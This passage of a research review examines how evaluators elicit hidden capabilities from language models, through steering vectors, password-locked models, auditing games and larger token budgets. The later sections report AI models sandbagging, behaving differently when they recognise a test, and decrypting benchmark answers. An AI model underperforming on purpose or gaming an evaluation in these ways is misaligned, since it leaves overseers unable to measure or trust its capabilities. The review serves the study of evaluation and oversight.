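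Nadaf describes the remaining 5 as invisible to every decoder, but 3 of them are the colour task. There are so few colours that the control probe had the right one among its top ten 88 to 99% of the time, which leaves little room to detect real knowledge. The probe also scored 0% on the past tense in base Gemma, where the simpler plain lens decoded 67%, presumably because the probe had to produce words that never occurred in its training.

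If a decoder succeeds in a test that controls for guessing, information about the answer is present, which is evidence against absence as the reason steering failed. Nadaf's data offer little such evidence. Two of the three decodable but unsteerable pairs concern sentiment, where the test was only whether an activation leaned positive or negative, and one of those two scored 42%, worse than a coin toss. The third is word reversal on base Mistral, with 14% decoded.

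A negative result is much less conclusive. An evaluator could easily fail to steer a model, and then fail to decode the answer, when the model can do the task but has not been given the right start.

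## How much reasoning can be recovered by steering a base model

A function vector pushes a model toward one task and stays the same throughout, which suits one-word answers. A solution to a maths problem can run to hundreds of words, and the right next step changes along the way, from setting out the problem to calculating, checking and trying another approach. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) gave base models a separate steering vector for each kind of step and used a thinking model to choose among them. This closed most of the gap between the base and thinking models or very little of it, depending on how the thinking model had been trained.

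### How the hybrid works

The method needs a base model and a thinking model trained from it.

1. Find the kinds of reasoning step. The thinking model answers about 12,000 exam questions, and the researchers average its activations over each of the 430,000 sentences it writes. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to rebuild each sentence's activation from at most three of a short list of directions. Each direction becomes a category, and another language model names it from example sentences ("Problem Decomposition", for instance). The final lists have 5 to 15 categories.
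2. Train a vector for each category. The base model reads the thinking model's solutions to about 9,800 questions, mostly in maths and science. Wherever its own first choice of next token differs from what the thinking model wrote, the autoencoder assigns the position to a category. Training then adjusts that category's vector until adding it makes the thinking model's token more likely. A second small network learns how strongly to add the vector.
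3. Let the thinking model decide when. On a new problem, both models predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token. If they disagree, the autoencoder reads the thinking model's activation and picks a category, and the base model writes the token with that category's vector added.

In one example, the hybrid had to find the largest possible value of a sum and first got 1. It then wrote that this seemed too low, tried specific values and reached the correct answer, 17. The base model alone got the problem wrong.

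The hybrid needs the thinking model to run the whole time, so an evaluator who has only the base model cannot use it. It is interesting as evidence of the abilities the base model had before the reasoning training.

### Gap recovered

Venhoff and colleagues measure success by the share of the score difference that steering closes:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (thinking − base)

Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (ORZ-32B) is a thinking model made from Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning (RL) alone. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model scores 69.5%, the hybrid 95.5% and the thinking model 97.2%. Steering therefore recovers 26.0 of the 27.7 points between the base and thinking models, or about 94%. On MATH500, a set of 500 harder competition problems, the scores are 61.1%, 81.8% and 95.8%, so steering recovers 20.7 of 34.7 points, or about 60%.

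An evaluator who treated the hybrid's score as the best this model could reach would underestimate the model by 1.7 points on the first test and 14.0 on the second. On MATH500, the hybrid gets more than four times as many problems wrong as the thinking model. The model and method are the same on both tests, and only the difficulty of the maths differs.

R1-Distill-32B starts from the same base model but was trained by distillation, meaning supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek's R1. With R1-Distill-32B as the guide, the hybrid reaches only 78.4% on GSM8K and 66.4% on MATH500, recovering 32% and 15% of the gap. The table shows the percentage of the gap recovered for all nine pairs. Its last column covers another 1,000 competition problems that the researchers kept out of training.

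| Base model | Thinking model | GSM8K | MATH500 | 1,000 further problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ORZ-0.5B (RL) | 83.0 | 95.3 | 107.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B (RL) | 71.3 | 82.7 | 88.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B (RL) | 87.8 | 49.7 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B (RL) | 93.6 | 59.8 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B (distilled) | −3.0 | 5.7 | −8.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R1-Distill-8B (distilled) | −3.4 | 1.2 | −5.5 |
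| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-14B (distilled) | 22.2 | 18.3 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B (distilled) | 31.8 | 14.8 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B (imitation, then RL) | 29.1 | 14.3 | 16.3 |

Venhoff and colleagues report averages of about 76% for the RL-trained pairs and 11% for the distilled ones. The 76% covers all three tests, but the 11% matches the average of only the first two. Including the third lowers it to about 8%, though the contrast is large with either figure.

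A high recovery percentage can come from a small gain. ORZ-0.5B has the highest recovery on MATH500, but it leads its base model by only 9.3 points, of which steering recovers 8.9. In the 32-billion-parameter pair, steering closes a smaller share of a much larger gap but gains more than twice as many points. A small thinking model solves mainly the easier competition problems, so the extra problems it solves were probably already within its base model's reach.

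In the first version of the study, published under the same title, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) reported recovery of up to 91% across three base and four thinking models. They concluded in the abstract that models acquire most of their reasoning mechanisms in pre-training and that later training teaches them when to use these mechanisms. The 2026 version limits that conclusion to thinking models trained by RL.

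### What the thinking model contributes

A hybrid could improve for trivial reasons, for example because any disturbance makes the base model write longer answers. Venhoff and colleagues checked this on two RL-trained pairs, ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B, by randomizing one component of the method at a time. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap for both pairs, averaged over GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing the category at random cut this to 20–28%. Replacing the trained vectors with random directions of the same length made the models worse than with no steering (−28% and −13%). Steering at random positions gave −8% for the small pair and 28% for the large one.

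The directions clearly matter, and so does the choice among them. But these checks do not show how much of the problem-solving the thinking model does. Steering starts whenever the base model is about to write something the thinking model would not have written, including an arithmetic error. For example, it starts at the token where the base model is about to write 7 and the answer is 8. Venhoff and colleagues count this as knowing when to apply a mechanism, but the thinking model has to do the calculation to detect the error.

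Rough arithmetic suggests that, contrary to their argument, a few vectors applied to 5 to 12% of tokens could carry enough information to dictate answers. In a 500-token solution with 12% of tokens steered, the thinking model makes 60 choices. With ten categories to choose from, those choices could carry about 200 bits, and a three-digit answer takes only about 10. Nothing suggests that the hybrid encodes answers this way.

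Stronger evidence comes from steering without a thinking model. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) describes steering vectors trained with RL inside a model whose weights stay frozen. With these vectors, the model does as well on standard maths tests as it does after full RL fine-tuning. The vectors are the same for every problem and every token, so the model itself must supply the answers, as with function vectors.

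Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of such vectors in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a single vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the starting model and full training, averaged over six maths tests. Its main effect was to make the model begin its answer with "To", as in "To solve this". Adding "To" to the prompt instead of using the vector raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Adding "Step" to the prompt also worked on an instruction-tuned Llama model, although there the last-layer vector closed only a modest part of the gap.

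Trained vectors do not always work in closely related models. When Sinii and colleagues moved a full set of vectors from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model to its instruction-tuned version, they gave 94% of the gain that vectors trained on that version would have given. But vectors from the 7-billion-parameter maths model made the instruction-tuned model of the same size perform worse.

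### Neither end of the gap is fixed

Gap recovered takes the base model's score as zero and the thinking model's as 100%. Both scores depend on elicitation.

At the lower end of the gap, Venhoff and colleagues gave the base model and the hybrid a bare question-and-answer prompt, so that any reasoning would come from the vectors. The thinking models' prompt also included an instruction to reason step by step. If one extra word can add ten points, a better prompt may recover some of what steering does. Suppose a better prompt had raised Qwen2.5-32B from 61.1% to 71.1% on MATH500 and left the hybrid at 81.8%. The gap recovered would then fall from 60% to 43% (10.7/24.7).

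One hybrid, paired with ORZ-0.5B, scored higher than its thinking model. It solved 39.2% of the 1,000 further problems against 38.5% for ORZ-0.5B itself, which gives the 107.4% in the table. A lead of 0.7 points on 1,000 problems could easily be due to chance, and the thinking model sampled its answers at random while the hybrid always took the most likely token. Still, the thinking model's score is a point of comparison and not an upper limit on what a hybrid can score.

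*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for this. It gave a 4-billion-parameter thinking model a prompt that asked it to match its confidence to the strength of its reasoning, identify the right framework for the problem and notice missing information. The model's score rose from 84.8 to 90.6% on MATH-500 (the same benchmark) and from 58.4 to 62.0% on the maths questions of a broad exam, but barely changed on a hard science test. An evaluator who had taken the unprompted thinking model's score as the maximum would have missed almost six points on MATH-500.

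Some of the thinking scores also look surprisingly high. In the Venhoff study, R1-Distill-1.5B scored 93.4% on MATH500 with a limit of 2,048 tokens. In the study by Nyandwi and colleagues, four larger thinking models averaged 81.4% on a sample of the same problems, with at least four times the token limit. Different graders may account for part of this difference. If the distilled models' scores are too high, the share of the gap recovered by steering is underestimated for those models. That could not explain the contrast at 32 billion parameters, though, because the points gained also differ. On MATH500, steering added 20.7 points with the RL-trained guide and 5.4 with the distilled one.

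### Using old abilities or learning new ones

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation teaches new ones. They reason that both kinds of thinking model score about equally well and yield categories of similar quality, so the difference must lie in the vectors. Vectors trained with an RL-trained partner also made the thinking model's next token easier to predict on problems outside the training set than vectors trained with a distilled partner did. The explanation is intuitive because RL reinforces only the model's own successes, whereas a distilled model copies a teacher that may reason in ways the student never did.

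The half about RL is well supported, both by the constant vectors trained by RL and by work on image generators. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) fitted constant vectors to imitate six image models that RL had improved at tasks such as writing requested text in a picture. Adding the vectors to the original models recovered 90 to 96% of the improvement.

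However, in the same study, Meral and colleagues also fitted vectors to models that had learned by supervised fine-tuning to draw particular fictional people, whom the original model could not draw. The vectors still recovered 68 to 83% of the gain in likeness. A fitted vector can therefore add something new if it is the same in every case, as a face is. In maths, the vectors could be adding a habit or a layout, but the steps specific to each problem must still come from the base model.

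The claim about distillation relies on steering having failed to recover much of the reasoning, which is weak evidence that the base model lacks the ability. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery may reflect poorly optimised vectors. The plain-language summary of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* on the conference website omits this caveat and says that imitation taught the models genuinely new skills.

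Several details make the alternative plausible. With R1-Distill-14B as the guide, 82% of the steering on MATH500 was in the category "Problem Restatement" and another 17% was in "Metacognitive Markers". Repeatedly steering a model to restate the problem is unlikely to help it much, whatever it knows. With ORZ-32B as the guide, the most common category was "Performing Calculations", at 37%, and the rest of the steering was spread over many others.

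The result can also depend on how the vectors are made. For one of the RL-tuned image models, trained to compose several objects correctly, Meral and colleagues recovered 12% of the gain with vectors made by averaging activation differences and 96% with fitted vectors. If they had only tried averaging, they might have concluded that RL had taught that model something new. Venhoff and colleagues also fitted their vectors, but trained them to reproduce the thinking model's wording. A base model that could take the same steps in its own words would still do badly by that measure if the thinking model's style was unfamiliar to it.

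The comparison is also limited, despite its nine pairs, because an RL-trained model and a purely distilled one share a base only at 32 billion parameters. The distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model comes from a version of Qwen specialised in maths, and the 8-billion one from Llama. Among the distilled pairs, recovery was close to zero for the two smaller models and averaged 15 to 20% for the two larger. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that larger base models already know more of what the teacher demonstrates, but it is equally possible that larger models are easier to steer.

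A more direct test would be to take problems that only the distilled model solves and draw several hundred unsteered answers to each from the base model. If none were correct, that would be stronger evidence for the authors' interpretation than a failed steering vector is.

### Where reasoning training helps

All the tests of the hybrid were in mathematics. The categories lean heavily towards calculation, which Venhoff and colleagues say makes other subjects hard to test. We can still ask whether the gap they set out to recover exists in those subjects. Nyandwi and colleagues compared 15 open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on six tests, three of which include images. Eight of the models were thinking models, and most of the rest were instruction-tuned.

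| Test | Thinking models | Comparison models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (maths with images) | 77.5% | 66.6% | +10.9 |
| MATH-500 | 81.4% | 74.3% | +7.1 |
| VisualPuzzles | 36.5% | 29.7% | +6.8 |
| MMMU (university subjects with images) | 59.2% | 52.4% | +6.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in 14 fields) | 51.4% | 51.5% | −0.1 |
| LogiQA2 (logic puzzles in words) | 54.1% | 58.4% | −4.3 |

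Thinking models did best on problems that called for a long calculation or a second attempt. GPT-4o marked the errors in every solution. On MATH-500, the thinking models reached the right answer in 41% of the solutions that contained an error, while the comparison models did so in 18%. On MMLU-Pro, the thinking models made more logical errors but also recovered from more of them, and the totals were level. On LogiQA2, the comparison models more often skipped steps and still got the right answer, since quickly recognising the form of an argument helps with these puzzles.

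The accuracy figures are better supported than this explanation. GPT-4o was given the correct answer before it looked for errors, which may have made it more likely to find them in solutions that reached a wrong answer. The models also differ in more than reasoning training. Only five pairs match in family and size, and some thinking models had larger token limits. With about 350 questions per test, the 4-point deficit on LogiQA2 could be partly due to chance. The advantage may also shrink as models get larger. In one family, the thinking version's lead on MathVista fell from 18.3 points at 2 billion parameters to 1.7 at 32 billion.

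Gap recovered is not a useful measure on a test like MMLU-Pro, where the gap is −0.1 points, because a steered model that gained one point would have a gap recovered of −1,000%. On LogiQA2, an evaluator who assumed the thinking version of a model was stronger and tested only that version would probably report too low a score.

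## Tests on models whose hidden capability is known

If a new prompt raises a model's score from 30% to 45%, the evaluator knows that the prompt helped but not how much ability it missed. The model's true capability might be 46% or 90%. Nobody knows the true figure for an ordinary model, so evaluators can't measure how close an elicitation method gets to it. Using a second model for comparison, as in the experiments on steered base models, doesn't solve this problem, because the second model's score also depends on elicitation.

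Researchers train password-locked models to perform well when the prompt contains a password and like a much weaker model when it doesn't. They measure the hidden capability by testing the model with the password, then try to reach the same score by other means. They can express the result as gap recovered, with the locked score as 0% and the password score as 100%. If a model scores 20% when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning restored 30 of the 40 hidden points, or 75%.

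The password must not give the model any help with the task, or the reference score will exceed the capability that was hidden. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, therefore ruled out such passwords. They also required the password to raise the score by 10 percentage points or more on at least one task, in a test with 100 samples.

### What a few demonstrations restore

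In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) locked models of about 7 billion parameters on four tasks. They then fine-tuned the models on correct demonstrations without the password and tested them on problems that appeared in neither stage of training.

| Task | Problems in the dataset | Demonstrations that restored most of the score | Final score close to the password score? |
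|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | Often 1 | Yes |
| Competition maths | 12,500 | Often 1 | Yes |
| Explaining the error in a program | 3,726 | A few | No |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | 15,439 | A few hundred | Yes |

Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU needed so many more demonstrations because its answers are so short. A choice among four letters contains at most two bits, so a model can memorise a handful of answers without getting any better at the exam, whereas a worked solution contains a lot of information and is hard to memorise.

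On the error-explaining task, the demonstrations seem to have been the problem. When Greenblatt and colleagues replaced them with explanations written by their own strongest model, the score came very close to the password score. Poorer demonstrations left a larger gap. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, an early and fairly weak model from Meta, outperformed it but often scored far below their own password scores, and adding more of these demonstrations did not help. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous biological and cyber abilities after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. Given their results, this could have produced too low a score.

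Training on one domain also restored performance in others. Models trained on 512 demonstrations from a single branch of maths, or a single level of difficulty, did as well across the rest of maths as models trained on a mixture. Training on programming helped with maths and vice versa, while on MMLU the transfer varied by subject. Transfer persisted when each domain had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. The researchers interpret this to mean that giving correct answers in general is a more prominent pattern in the model than giving correct answers in a particular subject such as biology.

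### Reinforcement learning without demonstrations

Evaluators may have no good demonstrations, especially if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people who would write them, but they may still be able to recognise a correct answer. Greenblatt and colleagues tried several kinds of reinforcement learning for this case. In the simplest, the locked model answers 640 problems once each, a grader picks the best 64 answers, and the model trains on those. They repeated this cycle 50 times.

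This depends heavily on how often the locked model already succeeds. If it solves 10% of problems, it produces about 64 correct answers per round, enough to fill the training set. At 1% it produces about 6, and wrong answers fill the other 58 places, though correct answers are still ten times as common in the training set as in the model's usual output. At 0.01%, about 94% of rounds produce no correct answers for training to reinforce.

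Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability on programming and error explanation. It did worse on maths, where the locked model performed like a 1-billion-parameter model and solved almost none of the problems. Briefly fine-tuning the model on mediocre demonstrations first often helped, because it gave the model some successes to learn from.

### Why the kind of output matters

Prompts and steering vectors require fewer resources than fine-tuning. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, compares all three on ordinary password-locked models and on "circuit-broken" models, which resist elicitation better. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability of both kinds of model. Activation steering did not, and this was clearly a failure of the method, because the models did well when given the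 password. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. Combining methods seemed to help, and the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the necessary access.

Answer length is a plausible reason for the difference between the two tasks. A multiple-choice answer depends on one token, so a prompt has to work only once. A program runs to hundreds of tokens, and the model can return to its locked behaviour at any of them. Suppose a prompt makes the model write each token as it would with the password 99% of the time. The model would then lapse on 1% of one-letter answers, but only 13% of its 200-token programs would contain no lapses (0.99²⁰⁰). The real effect is surely smaller, since many lapses are harmless and the model can correct others.

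*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which uses the same two kinds of test model, describes prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the opening of the model's answer. Prefilling restores part of the hidden ability without training or demonstrations. This partial recovery fits the account above, since a good opening helps, as starting with "To" did in maths, but doesn't determine everything that follows.

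Length does not explain why steering failed on multiple choice. To succeed there, a vector would have to activate the skill of answering, as function vectors activated the skills of forming plurals and past tenses in models that had not been locked. The methods tried in *The Elicitation Game* evidently did not find such a vector.

Long answers therefore make prompting harder but make each fine-tuning demonstration more useful. An evaluation team whose prompts recover all of a model's hidden capability on a multiple-choice exam could be badly overconfident when it uses them on a programming task. Prompts can also fall short on multiple choice. The MMLU models that Greenblatt and colleagues locked scored low even though every prompt included a correctly answered question.

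Format also affects models without a lock. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic warned developers in November 2026 that safety evaluation results can change depending on whether questions are multiple-choice or open and on the order of the options.

### A test in which the evaluators did not know the answer

Taylor and colleagues, from the AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a contest in which the evaluators, unlike Greenblatt and colleagues, did not know which models were underperforming. One team prepared five models, two of which were underperforming versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. One of these scored low on many tasks and the other only on capture-the-flag exercises. The other three models were harmless but had odd habits or other features meant to confuse the evaluators.

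The evaluators first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. They classified one of the five models correctly. The only model they declared fit for release was the one that underperformed on many tasks. Prompting raised the other underperformer's capture-the-flag score by 8 points, but the harmless models looked suspicious too.

They then had another 80 person-hours to fine-tune the models on up to 16 demonstrations written by a stronger model. A single demonstration raised the broad underperformer's scores enough for them to identify it. They still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because they ran out of time to train anything on capture-the-flag. In later analysis, Taylor and colleagues found that one correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in both underperforming models.

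Training on a different task did not recover the hidden capability if the model was already performing normally on that task. The earlier experiments did find carry-over between domains, probably because Greenblatt and colleagues trained on domains that were themselves locked, so every demonstration went against the locked behaviour. A model that already does its best on the training task has no such behaviour to correct. This is awkward for dangerous-capability evaluations, because evaluators would often prefer to fine-tune on harmless tasks and hope that the effect spreads.

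Training the models not to refuse requests also failed to restore their scores. Developers who test a "helpful-only" version of a model, with its refusals removed, may therefore leave other causes of a low score in place.

Harmless models also sometimes improved after a demonstration, so improvement is poor evidence that a model was hiding a capability. This limits fine-tuning as a way to detect hidden capabilities more than as a way to measure what a model can do. An evaluator measuring capability should report the higher score regardless of why the first was lower, which is why Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train on the evaluated task.

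The evidence is still limited. Both underperforming models came from the same original model, and every task had a clear right answer. If each model counts as one trial, a method that fails on 78% of such models would still succeed on both about 5% of the time.

### Do trained-in locks resemble natural failures?

Most low scores in real evaluations are not caused by password locks. Greenblatt and colleagues mention a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. The base Llama model that rarely named the category of a word is probably another example of a failure that nobody trained in deliberately. A method that removes a password lock might not fix either problem.

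The paper itself raises this objection and gives three reasons for it. A lock can be a simple rule, whereas natural failures may depend on context in complicated ways. A locked model still makes recognisable attempts at the task, which reinforcement learning can build on. And the hidden skill is unusually prominent because the researchers trained the model to be good at the task shortly before testing it. In an ordinary model the same skill may be much less prominent.

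Some of their experiments go part of the way to answering it:

- They replaced the password with a difference in language and notation, so that a model was good at maths problems in English and poor at the same problems in Spanish, or the other way round. This is closer to how real models fail, and a few demonstrations restored the ability just as easily.
- They varied how weak the locked model was. The number of demonstrations needed hardly changed.
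- They trained very small models (18 million parameters) to apply simple functions to strings of digits, and compared locks added at the end of training with locks present from the start. The deeper locks took two to four times as many demonstrations to undo, but did give way.

The digit experiment addresses the objection most directly, but it is also the furthest from a real language model. Another result weakens the paper's case. On two of the four main tasks, fine-tuning on a few of the weak model's own answers slightly raised the score, so almost any training seems to loosen these locks a little. In the digit experiment this happened only to models with a late lock, though the paper calls that finding preliminary. The paper argues that the effect is much too small to explain the gains from good demonstrations. That seems right, but the effect still suggests that a late lock is shallow.

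The researchers consider their results less informative about innocent elicitation failures than about deliberate underperformance, and warn that the results may make elicitation look easier than it is. Success on a locked model is best treated as a minimum requirement for an elicitation method. Failure is harder to interpret, especially on circuit-broken models, which researchers designed to resist elicitation and which may be harder than any case that arises by accident.

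Password-locked models also cover only part of what elicitation can add. The score with the password shows what the model can do with the right prompt. If it comes from a plain question-and-answer test, it doesn't measure what the model might do with further training, better tools or a far larger token budget.

### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

A password-locked model imitates sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, but has no motive for it, which is why Taylor and colleagues call theirs a proxy. A model that chose to sandbag after reasoning about its situation might reveal this in its written reasoning, or it might adapt to the evaluators' methods, making its capabilities harder to elicit.

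A model that sandbags on its own initiative has to notice that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is the ability to notice this, whether or not the model says so. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, distinguishes between using this ability to do worse on capability tests and using it to appear safer or more cooperative than the model is. Most of what developers published on evaluation awareness in 2026 concerns models appearing safer or more cooperative.

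In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited its models' limited skill at long software tasks as part of its safety argument and devoted a subsection to whether sandbagging might distort the capability scores. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to evade oversight unnoticed. It lists as limitations that these capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believes.

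According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the August report describes two possible motives for sandbagging. One is reluctance to behave dishonestly, which could, for example, lower a model's score on a test of deception. The other is a misaligned aim, such as improving the model's chances of deployment or reducing the monitoring it faces. People could also instruct a model to do badly. In response, Anthropic makes its tests more realistic, partly by building them from real internal transcripts, and also relies on other evidence, such as monitoring models in use.

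Evaluation awareness has been measured in audits of behaviour. A judge model rates, on a scale from 1 to 10, how far a model's internal activations connect a belief that it is being tested to what it does. A rating of 6 or more means that the belief shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of transcripts reached that level for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the effect on behaviour. The 43% figure also can't be applied to capability tests, where a model may have less reason to act differently.

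When a model recognises a test, the result can be biased in either direction. In a late 2026 post on measuring alignment, OpenAI describes models that often reason about the evaluation itself. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Capability scores can also be too high. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised that it was being tested on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, and decrypted the answers. A score obtained that way overstates the model's skill at searching.

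These reports give good reason to doubt a low score that rests on prompting alone. They do not show that developers' capability scores are too low, and none of them estimates the size of the error. Fine-tuning on the evaluated task is a partial safeguard because it rewards good performance in the setting where a model might hold back. It worked on both of the large models that Taylor and colleagues built to underperform. However, it does not guarantee protection against a developer acting in bad faith. *AI Models Can Provably Hide Arbitrary Capabilities* (Draguns, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain a capability that is provably hard for evaluators to elicit even with full access to its weights.

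## Which tasks gain from larger token budgets, scaffolds and feedback

A model that isn't hiding its abilities can still score low because it ran out of tokens or had the wrong tools. To measure this effect, evaluators have to give ordinary models larger token budgets and better tools. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested larger token budgets at the AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Exceeding the usual budget added about 12 points on two of their benchmarks and very little on three others.

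### Six models, five benchmarks and one scaffold

The main experiment covered Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six attempted the same tasks.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Tasks | Largest budget, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | Complete jobs on a command line | 86 | 10 million |
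| SWE-Bench Pro | Change the code of real software projects | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Solve expert-level maths problems | 12 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | Answer expert questions in many subjects | 100 | 5 million |
| HealthBench Hard | Reply to clinical questions, graded on physicians' criteria | 100 | 10 million |

Earlier AISI results on two cyber benchmarks, where most models were still improving at the largest budget, bring the total to seven.

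Every model used the same simple ReAct scaffold, in which the model reasons, takes an action, reads the result and repeats. On the first three benchmarks, the model had a command line and Python, and its files persisted between steps. On HLE and HealthBench, it had no tools. When the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model, so that the attempt could continue beyond the model's context window.

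McFadyen and colleagues ran every task five times with feedback and five times without it. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. Without feedback, the scaffold only acknowledged each answer. With feedback, it reported whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points the answer had earned, and a fully correct answer ended the attempt. An attempt also ended if another model classified three or more answers in a row as equivalent.

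### Capability curves and their slope

To draw a capability curve, McFadyen and colleagues find the token count at which each attempt first reaches its best score. They score the attempt as zero before that point and at its best score from then on, then average over all attempts. Suppose four attempts are made at a task, and one succeeds after 1 million tokens, one after 2 million, one after 6 million and one fails. The curve rises to 25%, 50% and 75% at those three points. It can never fall, because each attempt keeps its best score.

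The slope at the end of the curve indicates whether a still larger budget would have helped:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

Here y is the score, cap is the largest budget tested, and g is measured in points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 60% with 5 million tokens and 63% with 10 million, g is 3/0.301, or about 10. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as having levelled off when g is below 1.

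The next table gives the average gain from raising the usual published budget to the largest one tested, with the spread after the ± sign. Because the budgets grew by very different factors, the last column divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of that factor.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Largest budget, tokens | Gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 12 |
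| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench gained more than HLE per tenfold increase in token budget, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. Its raw gain looks small, but its budget rose by only about a third. HealthBench, by contrast, gained only a third of a point from a budget more than 600 times the usual 16,000 tokens, and every model levelled off within the usual budget.

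The spreads on FrontierMath and HLE are almost as large as the gains, so some models must have gained far more than others. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. That benchmark had only twelve problems, so each was worth 8.3 points and the average gain was less than two problems. The newer models may also have seen some of the problems in training, because McFadyen and colleagues used the public set.

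### Why AISI also reports 25% on software tasks

In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. This seems to contradict gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points on the same benchmarks.

The two gains are measured from different starting points. TerminalBench sets time limits rather than token limits, ranging from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours depending on the task, with a median of 15 minutes. McFadyen and colleagues converted this range to between 0.9 and 7.3 million tokens and measured the gain from the upper end. The 1.3-point gain therefore covers only the increase from 7.3 to 10 million tokens, while the 25% gain covers the whole tenfold increase from 1 million. AISI does not say whether 25% means percentage points or a relative gain. If it is relative, the average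 TerminalBench score of 66% at 10 million tokens would have been about 53% at 1 million.

The median time limit for published TerminalBench runs is 15 minutes, so most probably stop nearer 1 million tokens than 7 million. If so, the 1.3 points are a poor guide to what a typical published score leaves out. On SWE-Bench Pro, published limits of 50 to 250 turns correspond to between 0.5 and 16 million tokens, so two evaluators could both follow common practice and still give the same model token budgets that differ by a factor of more than thirty.

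### What newer models do with the tokens

McFadyen and colleagues asked whether newer models score higher because they solve new tasks, solve the old ones more reliably, or need fewer tokens. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it at least twice. From the oldest model to the newest, the estimated chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 25 on TerminalBench, 19 on HLE, 10 on HealthBench and 3.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models also solved the tasks within their reach more often, except on HealthBench.

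Token savings were less consistent. For tasks they could solve, the newest models used about a third fewer output tokens than the oldest on TerminalBench and about half as many on HealthBench. There was no clear change on FrontierMath or HLE.

A small fixed token budget can understate a newer model's ability more than an older one's, but only on some tasks. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, once models had begun to succeed, extra tokens tended to raise newer models' scores faster than older models' (the rank correlation with release date was 0.6 on both). On the three other benchmarks, the correlation was between −0.07 and 0.2. These correlations are rough because each benchmark had only six models.

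### More answers, with and without feedback

Most published evaluations that specify a submission limit allow one answer per attempt. The first two numeric columns below show how many points the models gained by submitting more than one. The last column shows the gain from splitting the largest budget across ten separate attempts and counting the task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Benchmark | More answers, no feedback | More answers, with feedback | Ten attempts instead of one |
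|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 9.3 | 25.2 | 18.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
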